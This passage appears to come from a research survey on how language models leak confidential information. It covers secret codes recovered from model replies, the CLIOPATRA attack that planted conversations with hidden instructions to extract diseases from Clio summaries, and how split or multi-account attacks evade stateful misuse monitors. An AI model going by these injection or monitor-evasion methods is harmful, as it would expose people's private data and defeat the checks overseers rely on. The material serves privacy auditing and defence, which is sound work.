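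A decoder trained on one instruction might do badly on another because the replies differ from those it was trained on, which could explain some of the low scores. That difference can't explain why the decoders for Opus and GPT-5.4 did better on the long policy than on the instruction they were trained for. But each column uses only ten test codes, so small differences in score mean little, and scores below 0.10 are probably due to chance in which codes were tested.

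An operator shouldn't respond by deleting the confidentiality instruction. The 160 direct requests tested each model with only one such instruction, so they don't show whether a model would still refuse to state the code if the instruction were more casual.

Suppression can't be the whole explanation, because reply length revealed the one-digit code for all six models, and avoiding a number in lists does not obviously change the length of a reply about something else. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training. Channel entropy for two-digit codes fell from 2.91 bits in the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to 1.37 bits in the final version. Later training increased the leakage, but more than half of the information was already leaking in the base version.

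Research on models' internal workings suggests how avoidance might arise. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) describes components of GPT-2 Small, a small, older model, that lower the probability of forbidden words. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept a model is told to suppress can still be recovered from its internal states, less easily than if the model mentions it but far more easily than if it was never in the prompt. Neither finding shows that the same process produces the leaks in commercial models.

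Fairoze and colleagues also argue that more capable models leak more. They found that commercial models with higher scores on a public leaderboard tend to write less varied digits, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Removing either of two models makes the correlation statistically insignificant, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

### How much the best results depend on the set-up

The perfect scores at two digits depend on the decoders having been trained on every code in the final test, though with different replies. This is realistic for short codes, because an attacker can practise on all 100 of them. An attacker can't practise on every nine-digit number, so the decoder has to learn a rule that works for values that weren't in its training data.

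The experiment with several numbers in the context did keep the test codes out of training, and its decoders recovered far less. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best decoder in the main test got 98.5% of digits right, but in this experiment recovery of the whole two-digit code was 1.4%, which is about chance. Recovery of four-digit codes fell from 82% to 1.4% for Opus and from 44% to 2.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both rates are still more than 100 times what guessing would achieve. The new codes are only part of the reason for the drop, because the main test's figures are the best of many combinations and the 82% required the adaptive method.

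A realistic context also reduces leakage in some models. The researchers moved the two-digit code from an explicit "secret code" instruction to one line of a memory file, and surrounded it with a biography full of other numbers. Either change alone left some leakage in GPT-5.4, but the two together reduced recovery from 49% to 1%. Recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus but stayed at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an operator can't rely on a realistic context to hide a secret without testing the specific model.

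The decoder for codes also needs to know how many digits the code has. The system prompt has to identify the value to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. Many real deployments do this, for example by telling an assistant never to reveal an account PIN. The codes in the experiments were random, but people choose PINs that look like birthdays, so real PINs could be easier or harder to infer. The test doesn't cover secrets in free text, such as the contents of a confidential letter.

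All these results come from ordinary requests. In a separate experiment with prompt injection, where an attacker inserts malicious instructions into the model's input, two of the models disclosed Social Security numbers in disguised form.

### Secrets in stories

Holtzman and West (2026) found leakage in open-ended writing without training a decoder. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, they gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the same model then received two stories written with different secrets and had to say which one was written with a given word as its secret. Random guessing would be right half the time.

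No story contained its secret word, but the second model picked the right story 79% of the time when Llama 4 wrote the stories and 78% when Claude Opus 4.6 did. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A reader who saw only one Opus story, with up to 20 guesses, named the secret word in 14 of 30 trials.

Telling the models to avoid every theme connected with the word pushed most of the scores below 50%. For Opus the score fell to 25%, because its story now resembled the secret less than an unrelated story did. A reader who knew about the instruction could reverse the answer and be right 75% of the time. The stricter instruction did make the words much harder to name, and correct guesses fell from 45 in 210 trials to two.

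Suppression is visible in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories even without a statistical test. Under the stricter instruction, 10 or 11 of the 15 stories it wrote for different secrets were about lighthouses, but the one it wrote when the secret was "lighthouse" was set in a hospital waiting room. That story looks innocent unless someone compares it with the others.

The length and form of the writing made a large difference. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models repeated a few stock jokes. Opus told the same one for 11 of the 15 secrets. Five-paragraph essays gave near-chance results for every model tested except Llama 4. So an operator whose assistant writes stories shouldn't take reassurance from the near-zero result for Fairoze and colleagues' open-ended templates, although a vivid word like "violin" can shape a plot in ways the number 37 can't. The secret word was also nearly the only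 thing in the prompt, and Holtzman and West suggest that a longer prompt might hide it among other influences.

### Other groups and newer models

No independent group seems to have repeated the tests with numeric codes yet. The closest result is in *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, whose abstract reports that harmless answers carry statistical signals about a hidden context even when a model never states it. The attacker practises on a weaker model and uses what it learned on a stronger one. With access only to the stronger model's outputs, the attacker succeeded up to 80% of the time on models that handle both images and text, and did better with more questions.

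In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) test whether a model leaks sensitive examples that an operator puts in the prompt to show it how to do a task. They plant identifiable strings in the examples, write requests designed to extract them, and compare the leakage with the limit that a privacy method is meant to guarantee. Fairoze and colleagues describe their own test as complementary to this one. *ContextLeak* counts a refusal of such a request as protecting the data, while their test starts from the refusal.

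For newer models, the best evidence is InferPriv, in which a recipient guesses sensitive attributes from an assistant's routine messages. Huang and colleagues found inferential leakage of 21.0% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 14.6% for Sonnet-5.5 and 13.0% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, even when the assistants had privacy instructions and only the recipient's first guess counted. Newer models therefore still leave clues that a reader can pick up. The study isn't a replication, because the recipient was an ordinary language model without special training, and the two papers share an author. It is not known whether a trained decoder could also recover a code from the newer models' random numbers.

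An audit result applies only to the model version tested, and that version can change without notice. xAI retired both Grok models in May 2026, after which requests using their old names silently went to other models, so Fairoze and colleagues had to leave them out of their later experiments. An operator should record which version it tested and repeat the audit after every change.

### What the test costs

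Collecting the replies is the main expense. The table shows what this would cost at list prices on 4 August 2026, rounded to the nearest dollar and excluding the computing power to train the decoders.

| Test | Requests | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, reduced | 4,000 | $54 | $209 | $25 | $3 |
| Two digits, full | 10,000 | $134 | $523 | $63 | $7 |
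| Four digits, fixed requests | 10,000 | $250 | $572 | $130 | $14 |
| Four digits, adaptive | 200,000 | $4,994 | $11,441 | $2,596 | $271 |
| Eight digits, adaptive | 400,000 | $18,146 | $33,374 | $9,162 | $999 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most expensive to test because it produces about eight times as much hidden reasoning as visible text, and the provider charges for both. The reduced test covers 400 codes, which is usually enough for two digits.

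An attacker pays the same prices but only once, because a decoder trained on the public model works on every customer's deployment of that model. The operator wouldn't see the practice requests, which go to the model's provider. The attacker doesn't need the operator's exact system prompt, as the results with different instructions show, and may not need to train on the operator's model either. A decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the uncertainty about Opus's two-digit codes to 4.9 bits, compared with 4.2 bits for a decoder of the same kind trained on Opus itself.

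## Checking answers and summaries in combination

The decoders in the previous tests needed thousands of practice replies. But when a chatbot answers questions about a database, a reader can sometimes recover a secret by subtracting one permitted answer from another, as in the earlier example of five companies' sales.

### Averages that reveal a salary

Suppose a company's chatbot is allowed to give average salaries but not any individual's salary. A manager asks about the ten people in the sales team, and the chatbot replies that they earn 50,000 on average. The manager then asks about the nine who joined before this year, and the answer is 48,000. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 432,000. Subtracting one total from the other, which statisticians call differencing, shows that Ann, the only new recruit, earns 68,000.

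The usual protection is a minimum group size, but this doesn't prevent leaks that come from the difference between two groups. If the chatbot refuses to give an average for fewer than five people, both of the manager's questions still pass. Raising the minimum to 100 wouldn't help in a larger company, because a reader could compare the average for a group of 101 people with the average for the same group without Ann.

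The operator could also refuse any question about a group that differs from an earlier group by fewer than five people. A user can get around this rule with three questions. Suppose the ten people in sales earn 500,000 in total, the ten in engineering earn 620,000, and the 19 people in the two teams who joined before this year earn 1,052,000. Any two of these groups differ by at least nine people, but adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives Ann's salary of 68,000 again.

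Each exact total or average is an equation in the employees' salaries, so before releasing another answer, the filter can test whether all the equations together determine anyone's salary. This requires a log of every earlier answer and the people it covered, not just the wording of the questions. If a reader asks in May for the average salary in sales, and asks the same question in June after Ann has left, the two answers together reveal what she earned. The operator must also decide what to do when an answer fails the test, because a refusal can itself reveal information.

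Giving less precise answers seems simpler, but it offers only partial protection. If the chatbot rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, the manager can work out only that Ann earns between 58,500 and 77,500. Further questions about other groups that include her can narrow this range.

### Reconstructing a database from approximate answers

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how much a reader can learn from many approximate answers. Their database holds one secret bit for each person, such as a 1 for someone who has a disease and a 0 for someone who doesn't. For each question, the reader selects a group and asks how many of its members have a 1.

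Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the first of two attacks from that paper. Suppose the database covers 100 people and every answer is wrong by less than five. The reader then proceeds as follows:

1. Ask about every possible group of people.
2. Consider every possible database, and discard any that disagrees with an answer by five or more.
3. Choose any database that remains.

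The real database always remains, and any other that remains is wrong about at most 20 people. Suppose a candidate is wrong about 21. It must make the same kind of mistake about at least 11 of them, for example by listing 11 sick people as healthy. One of the questions was about exactly those 11 people. The true count is 11 and the candidate's count is 0. No answer can be within five of both, so the reader has discarded this candidate.

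If every answer about a database of n people is wrong by less than αn, the reader can recover all but 4αn of the secret bits. When α is 5%, that is at least 80% of them. But the attack needs an answer for every possible group of people, and 100 people form 2¹⁰⁰ groups, about 10³⁰, so nobody could carry it out.

The second attack is practical. It needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find a close match to the database. However, it needs more accurate answers than the first attack, with errors well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so the counts must be off by much less than 1% of the database.

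A reader who already knows people's ordinary attributes can attack without asking about anyone by name. Counts of people with some combination of those attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can be enough. Giving a few badly wrong answers doesn't prevent the attack, since an efficient version still works when only three quarters of the answers are accurate.

Some of the same researchers have reconstructed data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent reconstruction. In 2018, the US Census Bureau demonstrated reconstruction on a larger scale, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data from the 2020 census. A failed reconstruction doesn't show that a database is safe. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that answers every question from a random half of the records. Nobody can reconstruct the other half, but the answers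 could still reveal everything about the people in the sampled half.

The number of questions matters as much as the accuracy of the answers. Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* describes the 2003 result as a choice between keeping the total number of questions small compared with the size of the database and adding so much noise to the answers that the database becomes almost useless. A chatbot that answers 500 questions about ten million customers therefore needs less noise than one that answers 500 questions about 500 employees.

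### How Clio summarises conversations

Summaries in ordinary language can also combine data from many people. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find out how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Its output is a set of short descriptions of common uses. It works as follows:

1. **Extraction.** A small language model describes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal information.
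2. **Clustering.** Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. **Removal of small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summary.** A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without personal information.
5. **Audit.** A linguistic judge grades each summary from 1 (it identifies someone) to 5 (it contains only general information). Clio removes summaries with a grade of 1 or 2.

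Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to detailed text. They rely instead on each step to catch what the others miss. When they checked the results for 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. But that check doesn't show how well the steps work against someone trying to defeat them.

### What CLIOPATRA recovered

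Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested this on their own copy of Clio. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations into real ones from WildChat and tried to recover the disease mentioned in each. They assumed that the attacker:

- knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of the possible diseases
- knows how Clio works, including its minimum cluster size
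- can add conversations to the data that Clio analyses
- can read the finished summaries

The attacker adds conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for Clio's models. If the clustering step groups them with the target's conversation, the cluster is large enough to keep, although only one conversation in it came from a real user. As with Ann's salary, the minimum size fails because the attacker already knows everything in the group except the secret.

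The table shows the results when Clio analysed about 1,000 conversations. In the first test, the attacker always named a disease, guessing from the known facts if the summaries didn't help. In the second, the attacker named a disease only when a summary revealed it.

| Models running Clio | Correct when always guessing | Targets with a disease named from a summary | Share of those correct |
|---|---|---|---|
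| Qwen 3 | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

Without any summaries, a language model guessed the disease correctly for 22% of the targets. The paper's main figure of 65% is for Qwen. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, which leaked the least.

The most serious harm in the Claude result was to the 17 of 100 targets whose disease the attacker could be sure of. Guessing without the summaries would have been right for only four of those 17. The average improvement on guessing, from 22% to 34%, does not show this harm.

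The attack became less effective as Clio analysed more conversations. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack recovered the disease for 26 of 100 targets when there were 1,000 other conversations, 8 when there were 10,000 and 2 when there were 100,000. Those last two cases show that leaks remain possible at that scale, but they are too few to estimate how often leaks would happen.

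Clio's auditor didn't stop any of these leaks. Annamalai and colleagues had it grade the 163 summaries from which they had recovered a disease in the runs with 1,000 conversations and five known symptoms, across all four groups of models. None received a 1 or 2, and 57.7% received a 5. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also failed to flag any.

In explaining its grades, the auditor mentioned that the summaries contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common. This is reasonable if the reader is a stranger, but the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and symptoms, while the auditor had only the summary.

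An operator can better stop the leak at the extraction step, since later steps can't reveal what it has removed. The Claude model used for extraction left the disease in 49% of its descriptions and the person's gender in 53%, despite its instructions. In a separate test on programming conversations, the attack recovered 56 of 100 secret access keys, and extraction had removed the other 44. Those conversations included a request for the key to appear exactly as written, which may have made the model more likely to keep it. An operator could also run a pattern detector on the extracted descriptions, which should catch many such keys.

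### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publication. They write that Anthropic commented on how feasible their assumptions were, acknowledged the overall risk and listed possible improvements. These included better filtering during extraction and summarising, and tighter restrictions on access to Clio.

Anthropic has since let three outside research groups design studies for the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, in a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The groups received only the tool's summaries and counts, which Anthropic also published.

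Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to examine the published data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they had two weeks and couldn't identify any users. The audit assumed an outsider who works only from what Anthropic publishes, so it didn't test an attack like CLIOPATRA, in which the attacker plants conversations.

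The appendix separately describes planted conversations as possible but impractical. An attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's details before it runs. They also cite claims that malicious actors already submit very large numbers of conversations.

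Random sampling is the strongest of Anthropic's arguments, because an attack can only work if the target's conversation is in the sample. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, an attack on a particular conversation will fail at least 99.9% of the time, however many conversations the attacker plants. The CLIOPATRA tests always included the target's conversation. A company that summarises all of its customer support chats would not have this protection.

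Requiring more accounts per cluster would also make the attack harder. Clio sets a minimum for both accounts and conversations, but the pseudocode for the test system checks only the number of conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, mainly to stop summaries from identifying particular software tools.

Readers can also uncover a small cluster by subtracting the published figures from the total. In the appendix's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if Anthropic withholds the remaining category, readers can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

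### Measuring leakage over a whole conversation

To compare the effects of different replies, an operator needs a score for how much a reader has learned. Glukhov and colleagues define one for their inferential adversary, the reader who asks permitted questions to become more confident about a secret. If p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the reader gives to the true answer before and after the conversation, then

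impermissible information leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before).

Suppose a reader's belief that Dana Reid is having dialysis rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The ratio of the new belief to the old is 3, and ln 3 is about 1.10, so the leakage is 0.75 × 1.10, or about 0.82 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

The formula multiplies by p_after so that small probabilities don't produce large scores. Rises from 0.001 to 0.009 and from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, but the first leaves the reader almost as unsure as before. It scores 0.02 nats, while the second scores 1.98. The score is negative if the reader becomes less confident in the truth, so an operator who reports only an average could hide serious leaks, because conversations that misled the reader would offset them.

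Scores for individual replies can't simply be added. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 1% chance that Dana Reid is having dialysis, and each of six replies contains an independent clue that triples the odds. One clue raises the probability to about 3%, but all six raise it to about 88%.

| Clues received | Patient's belief | Leakage since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.03 nats |
| 3 | 21% | 0.66 nats |
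| 6 | 88% | 3.94 nats |

Each of these replies would score 0.03 nats by itself, so a filter with a limit of 0.1 nats per reply would pass all six, even though together they leak more than 100 times as much as one. A better check compares a linguistic judge's estimates of how likely the secret is before and after it sees the whole conversation. The judge's probabilities need to be calibrated first.

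Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure in 2024 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. They selected questions that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and used the same classifier to filter the inputs and outputs of a larger model. A small model attacked the larger one, either by asking related questions that seemed harmless or by using PAIR, an established method for getting a model to answer a forbidden question. Attacks typically had about six exchanges. The table shows the average leakage in nats and how many times, on average, the filters flagged an attack.

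| Method | Attacker model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related questions | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Related questions | Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The related questions leaked more and triggered fewer flags in every comparison, although the difference in leakage for Mistral on chemistry wasn't statistically significant. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a reader going from a blind guess among four answers to about 81% confidence in the right one.

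These flag rates describe a 2024 filter, so they don't predict how a current one would perform. But they show why counting flags is a poor way to monitor an account. At 0.03 flags per attack, a rule that suspends an account after three flags would trigger after an average of about 100 attacks.

### Monitors that remember earlier requests

A monitor can judge all of a user's exchanges together instead of counting flags. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls this a stateful defence. The monitor records the user's questions and replies under a stable account and blocks the user if together they indicate misuse. Most evaluations of these monitors concern harmful tasks such as cyberattacks, but protecting a database raises the same problem.

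The monitor also has to act at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes a "harm window", which opens when an AI agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it completes the harmful goal. In its example, an alarm at message 1 is too early and would disrupt legitimate work, one at message 25 counts as a success, and one at message 71 is too late. For a salary database, the window would close when the chatbot gives the second average, because the operator can't take an answer back. The end of the window is less clear for a diagnosis that a reader infers gradually, so the operator has to decide how confident the reader may become.

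In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts. Their simulated attackers split a hacking task among several accounts so that each account's work looked like ordinary programming. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly all attacks that stayed within a single conversation.

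The new monitor gives each request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a request is suspicious enough, or a group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reviews the most suspicious examples together. Only about 1% of requests are noticeably delayed.

With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the monitor that checked conversations separately. This advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, that false positive rate means refusing about 400 harmless conversations.

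The recall figure also overstates how well the monitor would protect a secret. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor blocks any harmful request in it, even if earlier ones got through. The answers to those earlier requests might already have been enough to reveal someone's salary.

A monitor can also look for patterns across conversations after the answers have been sent. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam, a pattern that wasn't visible in individual conversations. Reviewing conversations afterwards can stop further misuse but can't prevent the first leak.

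All of these monitors need a history of questions and answers, which becomes another store of sensitive data. Deleting the history sooner reduces the damage if someone steals it, but lets a patient reader wait until an earlier answer has been deleted before asking the next question.

### Separate accounts and outside knowledge

Suppose one employee asks for the average salary of the ten people in sales, and another asks for the average without Ann. Both can work out what Ann earns if they share their answers, but neither can do so alone. The chatbot's log is the same whether or not they share them, so no monitor can tell from it whether anyone has learned her salary.

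*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A monitor with the full history of requests, every link between accounts that the service can detect, and unlimited computing power still can't identify which unlinked accounts are sharing answers outside the service.

The usefulness of such a monitor depends partly on how ordinary people use the service. If they usually request sensitive information from established accounts, the operator can block those requests from new accounts and inconvenience few people, but if ordinary users also arrive through new accounts, the operator must block many of them to stop an attack. When attackers can retry and learn from which requests get through, even the first case is no longer favourable to the operator.

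Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks that models refuse to do directly. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of requests from ordinary users who wanted the same pieces of information, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. On types of task that the defences hadn't encountered during development, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

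Their results apply when the service can't link an attacker's accounts. They suggest reliable identity checks, a cost for creating accounts, or control over how people use the answers. A company can link each employee's questions through their login, but it can't stop colleagues from sharing the answers. For a small database, it is safer to treat all employees as one reader, but then one person's question may prevent the chatbot from answering another's. The operator can avoid this by choosing a fixed set of averages, checking them in combination once and giving everyone the same figures.

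Outside knowledge causes a similar problem even with only one account. A manager who already knows nine of ten salaries can calculate the tenth from the average of all ten, but a monitor that assumes no such knowledge will treat the request for that average as a harmless first question.

Glukhov and colleagues' measure can show how much these assumptions matter. A clue that triples the odds of dialysis scores 0.03 nats when the patient's estimated chance starts at 1%. For a colleague who already thought the chance was 50%, the same clue raises it to 75% and scores 0.30 nats, nearly ten times as much. The operator should therefore set the limit for the best-informed reader it intends to protect against. For published summaries, it also has to allow for information that becomes available years later.

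## Testing what outputs reveal about the training data

Two salary averages, one that includes Ann and one that doesn't, can reveal what she earns. A language model's replies also depend on its training data, though far less directly. An outsider with enough replies may be able to work out things that no single reply states, such as whether a particular record was in the training data or what share of the records had some property. If another model wrote the training data, the new model can also pick up that model's preferences, even if no single reply states them.

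### How a membership test works

A membership test gives each document a score and classifies it as training data if the score exceeds a threshold. Yeom and colleagues based their score on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text, because models usually predict a text better if they were trained on it. Loss-based tests need the model's token probabilities, which many providers don't release.

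Papers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But AUC averages over all documents, so it can hide serious harm to a few people.

Suppose a hospital trained a model on the records of 1,000 patients with a disease, and an auditor has those records and the records of 1,000 other patients. Test A gives 100 of the training records higher scores than all the other records, and ranks the rest at random. Test B raises every training record's score by the same small amount. The table shows each test's results if the auditor accepts one false alarm among the 1,000 other patients. The results for test B are calculated for scores that follow a normal distribution.

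| Test | AUC | Training records identified |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | about 101 |
| B | 0.65 | about 5 |

Test A has the lower AUC, but it reveals the diagnosis of about a hundred people with near certainty. The difference is clear from the true positive rates at a low false positive rate of 0.1%, which are about 10% for test A and 0.5% for test B. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) cites a real example, a study of medical classifiers by Knolle and colleagues in which AUC could be close to chance while a small group of patients was highly exposed.

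An auditor needs several thousand records from outside the training data to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, because 1,000 records would produce only one false positive on average.

### A test that needs only text

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a test that doesn't need token probabilities. Like the n-gram filters described earlier, it looks for copied sequences, but it uses them as evidence about the training data. It works as follows:

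1. Give the model the first half of the document and ask it to continue. Do this 50 or 100 times.
2. For each continuation, calculate its coverage, which is the share of the document's real second half that lies in word sequences copied by the continuation. Count only sequences above a minimum length.
3. Combine the results, for example by taking the highest coverage, and compare the result with a threshold.

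Suppose the real second half is "the lamp went out before the boat reached the pier", and the model writes "the lamp went out before the keeper saw the boat". If the minimum match length is three words, the match is "the lamp went out before the". It covers six of the ten original words, so coverage is 60%. "The boat" also appears in both texts but is too short to count.

Taking the highest coverage makes sense because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by accident. One close copy is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, even if the other 49 continuations don't resemble it. Sampling more continuations improved the results, and a temperature near 1 (the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged) worked best.

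The table shows the AUC of n-gram coverage on three sets of Wikipedia text. In each set, the presumed training documents date from before 2017. The last column gives the best result from four tests that use token probabilities.

| Documents outside the training data | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4o | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-65B, best probability-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles written after 2023 began | 0.62 | not tested | 0.65 | 0.74 |
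| Articles written after 1 March 2024 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Recent versions of the older articles | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

On excerpts from books, the test had an AUC of 0.91 for GPT-3.5 Instruct. It also worked on data from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. In one fine-tuning experiment, coverage had an AUC of 0.85 for the largest model, compared with 0.92 for the best probability-based test.

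GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the comparison documents. Its AUC was 0.83 when they covered new subjects, but 0.55 when they were newer versions of the same articles. One likely reason is that a model has trouble continuing an article about events after its training, whether or not similar articles were in the training data. Another is that an old article and its new version share a lot of text, so a model that has memorised one may reproduce parts of the other. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o resist membership inference better, but they base this on the harder test, which used newer versions of the same articles. On the articles from 2024, GPT-4o scored worse for privacy than GPT-3.5.

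### A baseline that never consults the model

A simple check for this problem is to try to separate the two groups without the model. A "blind" classifier learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each group, such as the names of recent years. If it does as well as the membership test, the test's AUC doesn't show that the model leaked anything.

In August 2026, Maricato ran this check on the first set of Wikipedia articles in the table above. The blind classifier had an AUC of 0.97 and identified 90% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%. Tests that sampled continuations from open models and measured their overlap with the real text reached an AUC of at most about 0.6.

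A fairer comparison uses documents from the Pile, which has an official split between training data and test data. The blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.65. Chance differences alone would give an AUC of 0.5, so the two groups still differed somewhat. Adding the best overlap score to the blind classifier raised its AUC by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024, so the model's outputs may have added nothing.

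N-gram coverage may still be useful, since Maricato tested close relatives of it, on models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Maricato discloses substantial help from an AI assistant. Still, researchers need to compare a high AUC with a blind baseline before treating it as evidence of leakage.

The same models did leak contact details from some training documents. The preprint describes a test on 500 training documents that each contained a real email address or phone number. The model received the text just before the address or number and wrote 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked if a continuation contained the exact address or number and the model did not also produce it after text from an unrelated document. Pythia-6.9B leaked 83 of the 500, or 16.6%. Its rate was about 36% for code and similar files and 12% for prose. The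 smallest model, with 410 million parameters, leaked 5.6% of the 500.

The unrelated text rules out addresses that the model writes after any text, but not those it could guess from a name and employer in the preceding text or those that also appear in a near-copy of the document. An output filter with a list of the addresses would block these leaks, since the output contains the exact addresses.

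### When the training data contains a near-copy

News sites republish each other's articles, and hospital staff copy text from one note to the next. A membership test may therefore flag a document that was never in the training data because a near-copy of it was. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with LiRA, a strong membership test. An auditor using LiRA trains many "shadow" models, some with the document and some without it, and checks which group's losses on the document are closer to the target model's.

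The researchers trained 128 versions of Pythia-2.8B on news articles, randomly including or excluding each article under test. They also varied whether the training data contained near-copies of that article. A standard test compares only two of the four resulting combinations because it assumes there are no near-copies.

When that assumption held, LiRA was almost perfect. When the article was absent but near-copies were present, LiRA classified it as training data 99.7% of the time, although the auditor had set the false positive rate to 1%. Articles without near-copies had false positive rates of about 1% to 2%. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia text and GPT-2, the false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 81%.

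Even a few near-copies can make an audit unreliable. If one in ten of the articles absent from the training data has a near-copy there, the overall false positive rate rises from 1% to about 11% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%).

Removing duplicates before training didn't prevent false positives. The researchers deleted articles that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences with another article, then retrained the model. The less similar copies that remained still caused false positive rates of 92% to 99%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Paraphrases with almost no wording in common caused a rate of only 10%, so most of the effect comes from shared wording.

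A stricter threshold that allows for near-copies also fails. It lowered the worst false positive rate from 88% to 5%, but the test then identified none of the training articles that had no near-copies. An auditor could include the near-copies in the shadow models' training data, but would have to find them first. In a test with eight near-copies, the false positive rate was 70% when the auditor knew about one of them and 6% when the auditor knew about four.

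### What an auditor may conclude

A positive membership test supports the claim that the model trained on this text or on something with much the same wording. The second possibility is easy to test for, and the test had an AUC of 0.98 on the news articles. To show that the exact document was in the training data, Liu and colleagues recommend other evidence, such as the training data itself, signed lists of its contents or access logs. If the auditor can't rule out near-copies, they advise giving no verdict on the exact document.

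For privacy, it may be enough to conclude that the model trained on a near-copy of a text. If a model trained on one of a patient's two discharge letters, a test that wrongly flags the other letter still correctly shows that the patient was in the data. But if the near-copy is a template that the hospital uses for many patients, the same error could link a diagnosis to someone who has never had the disease.

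An operator auditing its own model can avoid most of these problems. Before training, it can set aside a random sample of records, so that the records inside and outside the training data differ only by chance. It should keep all records about one patient on the same side of the split, and report results for records with near-copies separately. A blind classifier should then score about 0.5. If it does, the operator can report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and examine the most exposed records, since a poor average score wouldn't show that the people in them are safe.

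### Inferring a property of the whole dataset

An outsider could use property inference to learn what share of a hospital's patients have HIV, for example. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks on models they had fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors.

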